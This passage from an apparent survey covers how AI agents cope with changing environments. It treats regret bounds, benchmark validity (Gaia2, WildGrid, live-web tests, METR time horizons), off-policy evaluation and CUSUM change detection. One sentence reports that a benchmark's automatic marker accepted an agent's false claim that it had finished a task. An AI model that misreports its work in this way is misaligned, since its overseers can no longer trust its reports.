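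Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) undermined this result in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* They proved that MASTER's tests for change cannot trigger in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps, or about 39 years at one step per second. They also calculated that in any run of up to 4 × 10^14 steps, MASTER's regret bound exceeds T, the most an agent can lose.

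In *DARLING*, the same researchers (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) report an error in the proof itself. They say a key lemma conditions on an event that changes the probability of certain random choices, but then keeps using the original probability. They doubt the error can be repaired easily. Wei and Luo credit two other groups with near-optimal bandit methods that need no advance knowledge, so the gap mainly concerns problems in which actions also change the state.

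*DARLING* presents a replacement method for environments that change abruptly. If an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode changes N times over T episodes, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(S × A × H³ × N × T). The method matches this rate up to logarithmic factors without knowing N. The proof assumes that random actions reach every state often enough and that changes are far enough apart for the agent to detect each one. In ten simulated environments, most of which violated these assumptions, the method still earned more reward than the methods it was compared with.

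### The cost of recomputing a plan

An agent that knows exactly what has changed must still work out how the change affects its decisions. A closed bridge alters one connection on a map but may change the best route from thousands of places. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) analyze how much computing time this takes. They start with a decision process the agent has already solved, change two transition probabilities for one action in one state, and ask for an updated estimate of the best policy's total reward.

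Over a long sequence of such changes, the worst-case average time per update is at least (SAH)^(1−o(1)), so it grows almost in proportion to the number of states (S) times the number of actions (A) times the number of steps (H). With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, that product is a billion. In the worst case, updating the solution is therefore little faster than solving the whole problem again. This bound assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that in general no algorithm can solve logical satisfiability problems much faster than by trying every combination.

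The proof turns another hard problem into a sequence of updates. Given two lists of n sets each, the problem is to determine whether any set in the second list fits entirely inside one in the first. If the conjecture is true, this takes about n² steps, even when every other pair of sets barely overlaps. Papadimitriou and Peng encode the first list in the transitions of a decision process, then encode the sets of the second list one after another through small changes to the process. If a set fits, the best achievable reward rises to at least H/4, and otherwise it stays below H/100. An algorithm that could update its estimate of this reward quickly would therefore solve the set problem in fewer steps than the conjecture allows. This applies to rough estimates as well as precise ones, because the two values are so far apart.

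Adding a new action takes much less computation. The time needed to update an approximate solution then depends on the number of steps and the required accuracy, but not on the number of states. A new action can only raise the best achievable reward, whereas a changed action can raise it in some states and lower it in others. An agent that gains a supplier may therefore have less to recompute than one whose existing supplier changes.

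Papadimitriou and Peng present this worst-case result as a warning. A price rise for one brand of tea probably affects few of a shop's other decisions. A language-model agent also doesn't store a value for every state, so the theorem doesn't establish how much computation such an agent needs. But a local change can still make distant parts of its plan wrong, and the agent has to check the plan to find them.

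### When change is predictable

The lower bounds on regret come from environments in which each new block makes earlier knowledge useless, but many real changes repeat. In *Learning and Optimization with Seasonal Patterns*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2020) study actions whose rewards follow cycles of unknown length, as when a retailer sells more coats every winter. The total change grows in proportion to T, so a bound based on a variation budget would allow a loss per step that never shrinks. Yet they prove that an agent can keep its total regret to about √(T × (T₁ + … + T_K)), where T_k is the length of action k's cycle. If the cycle lengths are fixed, the average loss per step therefore falls towards zero as T grows.

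Chen and colleagues' method first samples each action and uses Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into regular waves, to find the length of its cycle. It then keeps a separate estimate for each point in the cycle, such as Mondays or Saturdays. A learner that kept only the latest 184 visits would discard one Saturday's records before the next Saturday. Chen and colleagues also prove that regret must grow with the length of the longest cycle. A shop agent that runs for 180 days sees 25 full weeks but less than a year, so it can't learn a yearly pattern from its own sales.

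Change also matters less if it leaves the best action the same. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, analyse Thompson sampling, a method that chooses each action with the probability that it is currently the best one. They show that its average loss per step is at most

σ × √(2 × K × h),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The *entropy rate* h measures how uncertain the next best action remains to someone who knows all the earlier ones. If the best of two actions changes with a probability of 0.1% per step, h is about 0.008 and the loss is at most about 0.09 per step, for rewards between 0 and 1. If the best action alternates on a known timetable, h is zero and so is the loss.

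A news site with 25 slots for articles illustrates this. In the data behind the example, an article stayed available for 17.9 hours on average. With that lifetime, an article is replaced about every 43 minutes in the model, but the best article changes only about every 10 hours, because most new articles are not better than the current best. In a simulated comparison of two options, fast fluctuations that affected both equally made almost no difference to the loss. Similarly, a general rise in shop visits need not change which of two prices earns more.

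These low losses depend on prior knowledge. Min and Russo assume that the agent knows the probabilities that govern the changes, but not the current state. They suggest that a company that has run thousands of similar tests could use them to estimate how quickly its options usually change. A newly opened shop has no such history. A language model knows from its training that toys sell well before Christmas, so it doesn't have to learn the yearly cycle by trial and error, but it doesn't know how strongly this shop's customers will respond.

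The regret bounds assume that mistakes have milder consequences than they can have for a long-running agent. In the models of Wei and Luo and of Min and Russo, the agent's actions don't affect how the environment changes, unlike those of the robot that wears out its motors. Mao and colleagues let actions affect the state, but only until the next episode begins. None of these models includes an action with irreversible effects on the rest of the run, but a shop agent that goes bankrupt on day 60 of 180 also loses everything it could have earned in the other 120 days.

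## Why a fixed test stops predicting performance in use

A shop owner would want to know how often an agent will succeed before leaving it in charge. The usual evidence is a score on a *fixed test*, an evaluation whose tasks and environment are the same in every run. Even an accurate score on such a test can be a poor predictor of how the agent will perform in the shop.

### What a score averages over

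An agent succeeds more often under some conditions than under others. Let p(c) be its success rate under condition c, such as a routine order, a late delivery or a supplier's website with a new layout. If a share q(c) of the test's tasks involve condition c, the expected score is

test score = Σ q(c) × p(c), summed over all conditions.

In use, each condition makes up some other share w(c) of the work, so

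success in use = Σ w(c) × p(c).

Suppose 15% of the real work happens under conditions that never occur in the test, and the test represents the other 85% perfectly. If the agent scores 90%, its success rate in use could be anywhere from 76.5% (0.85 × 90%), if it always fails under the untested conditions, to 91.5%, if it always succeeds under them. Adding more tasks of the same kind to the test makes the 90% more precise but doesn't narrow this range. An agent that does 20 independent tasks a day has about a 4% chance of avoiding the untested conditions all day.

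A test can also include every condition but in the wrong proportions. An agent that correctly handles 95% of routine orders and 40% of disputed ones will score 89.5% on a test where 10% of the tasks are disputes. In a shop where 30% of the orders are disputed, it will succeed 78.5% of the time.

Developers can reduce both problems by drawing test tasks at random from real work. In a random sample of 300 tasks, a condition that makes up 1% of the work has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. But the sample can't include conditions that arise later. If another 1% of the work moves into new conditions every week, a test that covered all the work at the start will miss 15% of it after 15 weeks, leaving the agent's overall success rate uncertain by 15 percentage points.

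### What tests usually hold still

Tests omit some conditions by accident and others by design, because a controlled setting is easier to build and score. Most agent benchmarks reset the environment before each task, so an agent that records a wrong stock count fails one task at most. In a shop, the same error could make every later order for that product wrong. Long business simulations such as Vending-Bench 2 do not reset in this way.

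Benchmarks also usually keep their tools fixed, and most define success by a single explicit objective, as *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* points out. Real requests leave more unstated. Someone who asks a robot to bring supplies to a hospital room also expects it to respect access permissions and quiet hours, but a test that checks only for delivery would miss a violation of either.

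Fixed tests also often pause the environment while the agent works. *ARE* (2025), which presents a platform from Meta Superintelligence Labs for building simulated environments, gives SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and τ-bench, a test of customer service, as two well-known examples. A model can then think for ten minutes without penalty, although a real customer might have left by then.

### A test in which the clock keeps running

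Gaia2, a benchmark built on the ARE platform, does not pause the environment while the agent works. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Friends reply, emails arrive and appointments move whether or not the agent is ready, and the phone's clock advances by the time the model spends generating text. In one scenario, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, then order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

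A scenario counts as a success only if the agent makes all the changes that a human annotator specified, in a valid order and on time. The agent can read without penalty. The automatic checker's verdicts matched human verdicts on 98% of 450 runs.

The table shows success rates in percent for some of the models tested. The overall score is the average across seven groups of scenarios, four of which appear here. The labels after GPT-5 refer to how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

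| Model | Carrying out instructions | Search | Adapting to events | Timed tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 25.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 18.2 |

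GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score but failed every timed task. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time models spent generating text, GPT-5 solved 34.4% of these tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Delay therefore explains about a third of GPT-5's failures on timed tasks. Some of the rest may be due to the software around the model, which allowed only one action at a time although some scenarios call for several at once.

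More reasoning raised GPT-5's overall score from 18.2% to 42.1% but lowered its score on timed tasks from 5.2% to zero. A developer who chose the reasoning setting using a test that ignored elapsed time would have picked the worst setting for meeting deadlines. The overall score also depends on the mix of scenarios. On a test containing only the first two groups in the table, GPT-5 (high) would have scored 74.4%, which would have been just as accurate for that mix.

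Another group of scenarios adds random tool failures, altered tool interfaces and irrelevant messages to a sample of the ordinary ones. GPT-5 (high) solved 35.4% of these, against an average of 48.2% across the five ordinary groups. This suggests a loss of about 13 points, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same scenarios.

These models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so 42% is not a current limit. The benchmark's designers expected scores to rise quickly. Gaia2's events follow a script, and each scenario starts from a clean phone, so it doesn't test whether an agent can run for weeks while the rules gradually change.

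### When the test itself is noisy

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* presents WildGrid, a grid puzzle that relaxes several assumptions at once. The agent has to collect three key fragments and open a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, and some of the cells in that area are shown incorrectly. Hazards spread, the reliability of moves can shift every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the game teleports the agent to a landing pad. After 100 steps, the agent's abilities change, so moves may fail more often or sensing may use more energy.

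Each model played 50 random games on each size of grid, with these results:

| Model | Games won, 6 × 6 | Games won, 8 × 8 | Games won, 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the rankings are unstable, with Gemini 3 Pro best on the smallest and largest grids and Gemini 3 Flash best on the middle one. They attribute this to how well each model's strategy suits the conditions, but chance could explain much of the instability. If a model wins about half its games, the standard error of its win rate over 50 games is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 10 points, so a gap usually must be nearly 20 points for chance to be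 an unlikely explanation.

On the 8 × 8 grid, Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro by only 14 points. The largest gap among the top four models on any grid was 20 points, and with 18 pairs to compare, one gap of that size is not surprising. Over all 150 games, Gemini 3 Flash won 41%, Gemini 3 Pro 39% and GPT-5.2 38%, which is nearly a tie. If the models all played the same 50 maps, a map-by-map comparison could measure the differences between them more precisely.

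There is better evidence that larger grids are harder. The top four models together won 45% of games on the smallest grid and 31.5% on the largest, a drop of almost three standard errors. But two of the four did better on the largest grid than on the middle one.

The paper also varies one disturbance at a time, with only five games per setting. The standard error can therefore reach 22 points, so even the striking results are better treated as ideas for further tests. For example, moderate noise in the observations appeared to help two models, and GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the teleports came every 10 steps. Running the same tasks with and without a change, as the AGNI benchmark does, is a more sensitive design.

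The highest achievable score on WildGrid may also be below 100%. By default, the map starts with only two of the three key fragments. The agent has to get the third from a tile with hidden rules or by uncovering a hidden cell. Both depend partly on luck, so even perfect play might not win every game.

### Tests on live websites

A developer can test an agent on the real web instead of simulating change. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. Several companies had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier test that also used live sites. On the new tasks, OpenAI's Operator succeeded 61.3% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 56.3% of the time. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%.

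This drop mainly shows what happens when a test covers too few conditions and marks agents' work too generously. Changes to websites aren't the main reason for it, because both tests ran on live sites. WebVoyager covered only 15 sites, and many of its tasks were easy. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple program that searched Google, opened a result and did nothing else on the site. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of the new ones. WebVoyager's automatic marking was also unreliable, partly because it could accept an agent's false report that it had finished. Xue and colleagues had people mark every run and told the agents not to use Google.

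Their preparatory work gives more direct evidence of change. They checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks with recorded solutions, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. If these 47% had all worked at first and expired at a steady rate over two years, the collection would have lost about 2.6% of its remaining tasks each month. Some were probably faulty from the start, so the true rate may be lower.

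A live test avoids stale copies of websites, but its results are harder to compare over time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran 22 combinations of models and agent software on the same benchmark, and the best scored 42.3%. Operator had earlier scored 61.3%, but the drop doesn't show that agents had become worse, because the agents were different and the websites could have changed. Xue and colleagues also intend to replace tasks as they expire, so later scores on the benchmark may come from different tasks.

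### What fixed tests are good for

This difficulty is the best argument for keeping some tests fixed. If two agents face identical tasks in an identical environment, neither can score higher because the web happened to be easier to use during its run. A developer can also rerun a failed task to find the cause. In *ARE*, a simulation with the same starting state and random seed unfolds in the same way each time, apart from what the agent does, so a test can include events that happen during the task and still be repeatable.

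Fixed tests are also useful for checking whether an update has damaged an agent. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, criticise reliance on static benchmarks but defend this use. If a model loses 20 points on a standard test after its developers refresh the training data, the drop is informative even if the score itself means little. El Filali and Bedar also accept using rankings to choose between models, if models can still score higher on the test and its answers have not leaked into the training data.

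A developer can learn more by testing the agent on both a fixed test and a fresh sample of current work. If the agent keeps scoring 85% on the fixed test while its success rate on current work falls from 80% to 70%, the work has probably changed. If both scores fall, the agent has probably changed, perhaps because a provider updated the underlying model.

### The cost of testing again

A fresh sample has to be large to reveal a small decline. With 400 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points and the 95% margin of error is about 5 points. If success falls by 1 point a week, the decline takes about five weeks to reach that margin. By then, an agent that does 100 tasks a day would have failed nearly 90 more tasks than if its success rate had held steady.

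Even this assumes that the developer knows the original success rate exactly. If the developer estimated it from an earlier sample of 400 tasks, both scores contain error, and the margin of error for their difference is about 7 points. The decline then takes seven weeks to detect. Testing every week and fitting a trend to the results shortens this by only one week and uses 2,800 tasks instead of 800.

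A developer needs about 9,600 tasks to measure a success rate to within 1 point. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the ten best runs on the live-web benchmark cost between $171 and $1,610 for 300 tasks, or $0.57 to $5.37 per task. At those prices, a 400-task sample costs roughly $230 to $2,150, and a 9,600-task sample costs roughly $5,500 to $51,500. These figures exclude the cost of collecting the tasks and checking the answers.

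Repeating the same tasks reduces the noise. If only a tenth of 400 tasks switch between success and failure, the margin for the difference is about 3 points instead of 7. This precision is useful for testing a new version of an agent. But if the developer also keeps the environment frozen, weekly reruns will never show a decline caused by changes in the outside world.

### Predicting future performance from past records

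An agent's own work produces records without extra testing. But those records describe past behaviour under past conditions, and the agent's behaviour may have caused some of the change in those conditions. Chandak and colleagues developed a method called OPEN for this case. It uses records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform in future, a task known as *off-policy evaluation*.

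Suppose the robot that wears out its motors by running chose at random each day, walking 80% of the time and running 20%, and its owner wants to know what would happen with those proportions reversed. OPEN first estimates what the new policy would have earned in the past. It multiplies each day's reward by the new policy's probability of that day's action, divided by the old policy's. Each running day therefore counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times, and each walking day 0.2/0.8 = ¼ times. With fresh motors, the weighted average is 0.2 × 4 × 10 + 0.8 × ¼ × 8 = 9.6 a day, which is exactly what the new policy would earn.

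The past trend also needs correcting. If each day of running cuts later rewards by 1%, the records show an average decline of 0.2% a day, because the robot ran on one day in five. Extending that trend for 100 days would predict a daily reward of about 7.9, but under the new policy the decline would be 0.8% a day and the reward would fall to about 4.3. OPEN therefore weights the records a second time, according to how likely the new policy was to take the action that preceded each change. Running days then account for 80% of the weight, and the estimated decline becomes 0.8% a day.

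These weighted estimates are very noisy. With fresh motors, a single day's estimate is 40 if the robot ran and 2 if it walked, although the true average is 9.6. A plain regression of each day's estimate on the previous one would therefore understate the link between days. OPEN filters out some of the noise with still earlier estimates, a technique called *instrumental-variable regression*, before it projects the trend forward.

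The method depends on three assumptions:

- The way performance changes is itself fixed, and the policy's past performance is enough to predict the next change for any given behaviour.
- The old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. If the robot had never run, its records could not show what running does to the motors.
- Performance in one period is correlated with performance in the next.

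Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the robot and on simulations of diabetes treatment, air ambulances and a car whose engine wears down. OPEN generally predicted future performance better than methods that ignored change or assumed all of it had outside causes. Its estimates could still vary widely when conditions changed fast.

Long tasks make this variation worse because the weights multiply at every decision. If the new policy is four times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 actions, the combined weight is about a trillion, and one record can dominate the estimate. A language-model agent often makes hundreds of decisions and can phrase each one in many ways, so its old records may contain few sequences that a substantially different agent would repeat. The first assumption also rules out sudden changes, such as a supplier closing abruptly after years of gradual decline.

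### Time horizons and tests that wear out

A test can also become too easy as agents improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress with a *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The horizon does not measure how long the model runs. A model with a 12-hour horizon should therefore fail about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours.

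METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot before its update in November 2026. At the faster rate, if a test's tasks are eight times as long as the best model's horizon, the best model about a year later will be able to solve half of them. The November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who present the update, conclude that the abilities models need for AI research are advancing fast and becoming harder to measure.

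Estimates become imprecise as a model approaches the limits of a test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly saturated the test, which had few very long tasks. For many of the longest, METR had estimated rather than measured how long a person would take. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks to measure this would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

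The trend is more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

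Equal ratios on the time-horizon scale don't always represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. An increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represented much less progress than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

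It is less clear how far these gains extend to work that is hard to mark. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can use those checks in training. METR's latest tests include tasks that call for judgement. One task was to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of a shop agent's work is similarly hard to mark, since the owner may need weeks of returns and reviews to tell whether a new supplier was a good choice.

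## Detecting a change that nobody announces

A supplier can become unreliable without notice, but a few failed orders close together may also be bad luck. An agent that reacts to every failure will drop good suppliers, but if it waits for certainty, it will keep paying a bad one. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, traces statisticians' work on this dilemma to factory quality control in the 1920s.

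### Adding up the evidence

An early method, the Shewhart chart, compares each new result with a limit and ignores the results before it. That is enough to catch a machine that breaks down outright, but one failed order is weak evidence about a supplier. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative sum* procedure, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe how it works:

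1. Score each new result with the logarithm of a ratio: the result's probability after the change, divided by its probability before the change.
2. Add the score to the running total.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

If W is the total and ℓ(x) is the score of result x, each update is W_new = max(0, W_old + ℓ(x)).

In the running example, a reliable supplier fails 5% of the time and an unreliable one 20%. A failure adds log(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 to the total, and a success changes it by log(0.80/0.95) = −0.17, so about eight successes cancel one failure. While the supplier is reliable, the scores average −0.09 per order, so the total stays near zero. Once the supplier becomes unreliable, they average +0.14 and the total starts to climb. Hospitals use the same two scoring formulas to watch for rising complication rates,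 as *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* explains.

The reset in step 3 keeps a long run of successes from hiding a later change, as the prediction step does in the belief update. Without the reset, if a supplier became unreliable after 100 reliable orders, the total would typically take about 67 more orders just to return to zero. Unlike the belief update, CUSUM needs no estimate of how often suppliers change.

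### False alarms and delay

A lower threshold catches changes sooner but raises more false alarms. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, the average measurement rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th measurement, which is too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 measurements after the change. With a threshold of 1, it raises a false alarm at measurement 112. The delay in calendar time depends on how often the agent gets a result, since 60 measurements take two months at one a day and one second at 60 a second.

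Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, analysed how good the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay can be. He measured false alarms by the average number of observations before one occurs when nothing has changed. He measured delay by its average in the worst case, over every possible moment of change and every possible history before it.

Lorden treated CUSUM as a series of overlapping tests. The agent starts a new test before every order, and each test adds up the scores from then on without resetting. CUSUM raises its alarm when the first of these tests reaches the threshold. If the supplier is still reliable, each test has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching a threshold of log(1,000), or about 6.9. Lorden proved that false alarms are then at least 1,000 orders apart on average. In general, a threshold of log γ keeps them at least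 γ observations apart on average.

After a change, the total rises by an average of I per observation, where I measures how much information each result carries. The delay is therefore roughly

delay ≈ log γ / I.

For the supplier, this is 6.9/0.14, or about 50 orders. At ten orders a week, the agent would take five weeks to notice. Lorden also proved that, as false alarms become very rare, no other method can achieve a substantially shorter worst-case delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 16 orders to the delay.

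The figure of 50 orders is an approximation, and it is too high for this example. With a threshold of 6.9, false alarms would be more than 10,000 orders apart, which is far stricter than the shop requires. A threshold of about 4.1 gives one false alarm per 1,000 orders and cuts the average delay to about 27 orders, or just under three weeks. At that threshold, three failures in a row are enough to raise the alarm.

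How many false alarms the agent should accept depends on what it does next. A false alarm does little harm if the agent only phones the supplier to ask, but much more if it drops the supplier. The acceptable rate also depends on how many suppliers the agent monitors. With 40 suppliers, each with its own detector set to one false alarm per 1,000 orders, the agent would get a false alarm about every two and a half weeks. Restoring the original overall rate would add about 26 orders to each detection delay.

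### Late results and small changes

These delays are measured in results received, so waiting for results adds to them. If the shop learns only three weeks after ordering whether the goods were sound, the average delay grows from under three weeks to nearly six, and the agent places about 30 more orders before it detects the change. Hospitals can wait much longer for results. *CGR-CUSUM* compares several ways of monitoring implant surgery, including a CUSUM that scores each operation by whether the implant fails within a year. That CUSUM therefore runs a year behind methods that update as failures occur. The two continuously updated methods mostly raised alarms much sooner, but they missed two hospitals that the one-year scoring flagged, and one produced one false detection and the other two. A shop agent could similarly score a late delivery as soon as it is overdue instead of waiting for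 the order to close.

Smaller changes also take longer to detect. For small shifts, the information in each result is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect. The shop's detector takes 27 orders to detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 20%, but about 120 to detect a rise to 10%. A mild decline can do more damage than a severe one before it is detected. In this case, the smaller rise causes about six extra failures on average before the alarm, and the larger rise causes about four.

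The detector does especially badly with the smaller change because its scores assume a rise to 20%. At any failure rate below about 11%, the total still tends to fall, and the alarm goes off only when failures happen to occur close together. A designer who knows that mild declines are likely can set the detector's scores for 10% instead, but it will then react more slowly to severe declines.

A language-model agent rarely has a known failure rate from before a change, let alone after it. Many reinforcement-learning agents also lack a single number to monitor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, 2024) develops detectors for shifts in the states these agents visit, in their behaviour or in their uncertainty. These signals cover more kinds of change than a failure rate does, but an agent's behaviour can also shift because the agent is still learning.

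### Options the agent has stopped using

CUSUM detects a change by adding up results, and a supplier that the agent has dropped produces none. The agent will notice if its current supplier gets worse but not if a dropped one gets better, so it may keep using a second-best supplier indefinitely without seeing anything go wrong.

Standard bandit algorithms try every option now and then. UCB, a common family of these algorithms, adds a bonus to the estimate of each option the agent has rarely tried, then picks the option with the highest total. But the number of times it tries an option that looks inferior grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. The agent tries that option roughly as often between orders 1,000 and 10,000 as between orders 100 and 1,000. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) notes that this is too few trials to detect when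 a rejected option has improved.

The usual remedy is *forced exploration*, in which the agent regularly tests every option, regardless of its estimates. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) reserves some choices for uniform sampling, makes the rest with UCB, and resets the estimates when a detector finds a change. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, use CUSUM as the detector in a similar design.

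Suppose the agent has dropped supplier B, whose failure rate has since fallen from 20% to 5%. To detect an improvement, the agent reverses the scores, so that a success adds 0.17 and a failure subtracts 1.39. If it accepts one false alarm per 1,000 test orders, it needs about 41 test orders on average to detect the change. At one order a week, that takes 41 weeks, longer than a 180-day run. Accepting one false alarm per 100 test orders reduces the average to about 20 orders, and may be reasonable if a false alarm only means using B for a while.

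Testing B while it is still unreliable costs an average of 150 more per order than using a reliable supplier, given the earlier cost of 1,000 per failed order. Weekly tests over 26 weeks would cost 3,900 if B never improved. Testing is worthwhile only if B would offer something the present supplier doesn't, such as a lower price, and enough of the run remains to benefit from it.

The 2019 paper puts the typical number of tests on the order of √(A × C × T), where A is the number of options, C the number of changes and T the number of choices. With five suppliers, two changes and 257 orders (ten a week for 180 days), this is about 50 test orders, or a fifth of the total, but the formula gives the number only up to a constant factor. The agent also has to know C in advance, which it usually doesn't. If all options tend to change at the same time, it can skip the forced tests, because a change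 in the supplier it uses also signals a change in the others.

*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) suggests instead using a learner designed to settle more slowly on the option that seems best, so that it tries the other options often enough to need no separate tests.

### Detecting and identifying a change in a hidden rule

A CUSUM works only after someone has decided what to monitor and what a change would look like. Even then, an alarm shows that more orders are failing, but not why. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language-model agents can discover a hidden rule for themselves, notice an unannounced change in it and work out what changed.

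The benchmark has 256 evaluation episodes, set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each one, the agent handles 96 cases in 12 batches of eight. Every case lists eight numbers, and the agent picks one of four actions, ranging from a weak intervention to a strong one. A hidden rule combines only three of the numbers into a score, which determines how much each action earns. The rule may add the three numbers up, require all of several conditions, require any one of them, or check the numbers in order of priority. The agent knows these four types of rule but not which one applies.

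Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 test cases, called probes, and see what every action would earn in each. After batch 5, 6 or 7, the rule changes without notice. A new factor replaces one of the three, and another factor reverses its effect, so that a high value that used to favour a stronger action now favours a weaker one, or the other way round. The agent keeps all its probe results and past rewards, but the software deletes the earlier cases and the actions the agent chose. A fall in rewards can therefore alert the agent to a change, but the agent has to probe again to find out what changed.

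Wang and colleagues measure performance by *calibrated accuracy*, where choosing at random scores 0% and always choosing the best action scores 100%. Actions that are nearly as good as the best earn partial credit. To measure *change recognition*, they ask the agent to describe the rule before and after the change, then compare the differences it describes with the true differences. Missed changes and false reports both lower this score.

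The table shows the results in the standard setting, followed by calibrated accuracy in three variations. In the first, the rule never changes. In the second, earlier cases stay visible, so the agent has evidence it did not have to collect. In the third, the agent must make a minimum number of probes before each batch.

| Model | Probes per episode | Change recognition | Calibrated accuracy | No rule change | Earlier cases visible | Forced probing |
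|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 63.7% | 67.3% | not run | not run | not run |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99 | 47.6% | 61.9% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 113 | 44.5% | 52.9% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42 | 25.9% | 37.7% | 50.6% | 33.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23 | 10.0% | 35.1% | 41.1% | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 13 | 10.3% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 36.5% | 22.0% |
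| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 13.8% | 12.3% | 12.4% | 28.2% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 6.3% | 8.1% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |

The change hurt every model that had learned the first rule. In the first batch afterwards, the six models clearly above chance lost an average of 26.9 points of calibrated accuracy. In the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. Only 40 to 56 cases remained after the change, so the models might have recovered further in a longer episode.

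Keeping the rule fixed raised calibrated accuracy by 6.2 points on average, and leaving earlier cases visible raised it by 9.4. These averages omit Qwen3.5-9B; including it, the averages across all seven models that had these extra runs are 5.3 and 10.3. The gain from keeping the rule fixed came mostly from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Luna. The two weakest models gained less than a point, probably because they had barely learned the first rule, so changing it did little to lower their accuracy.

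GPT-6 Sol also gained only 0.6 points, well within chance. Wang and colleagues think it was already close to the best it could do with a fixed rule. But its accuracy also fell sharply when the rule changed. Another possible reason is that it explored less when nothing changed, making 57 probes per episode instead of 99.

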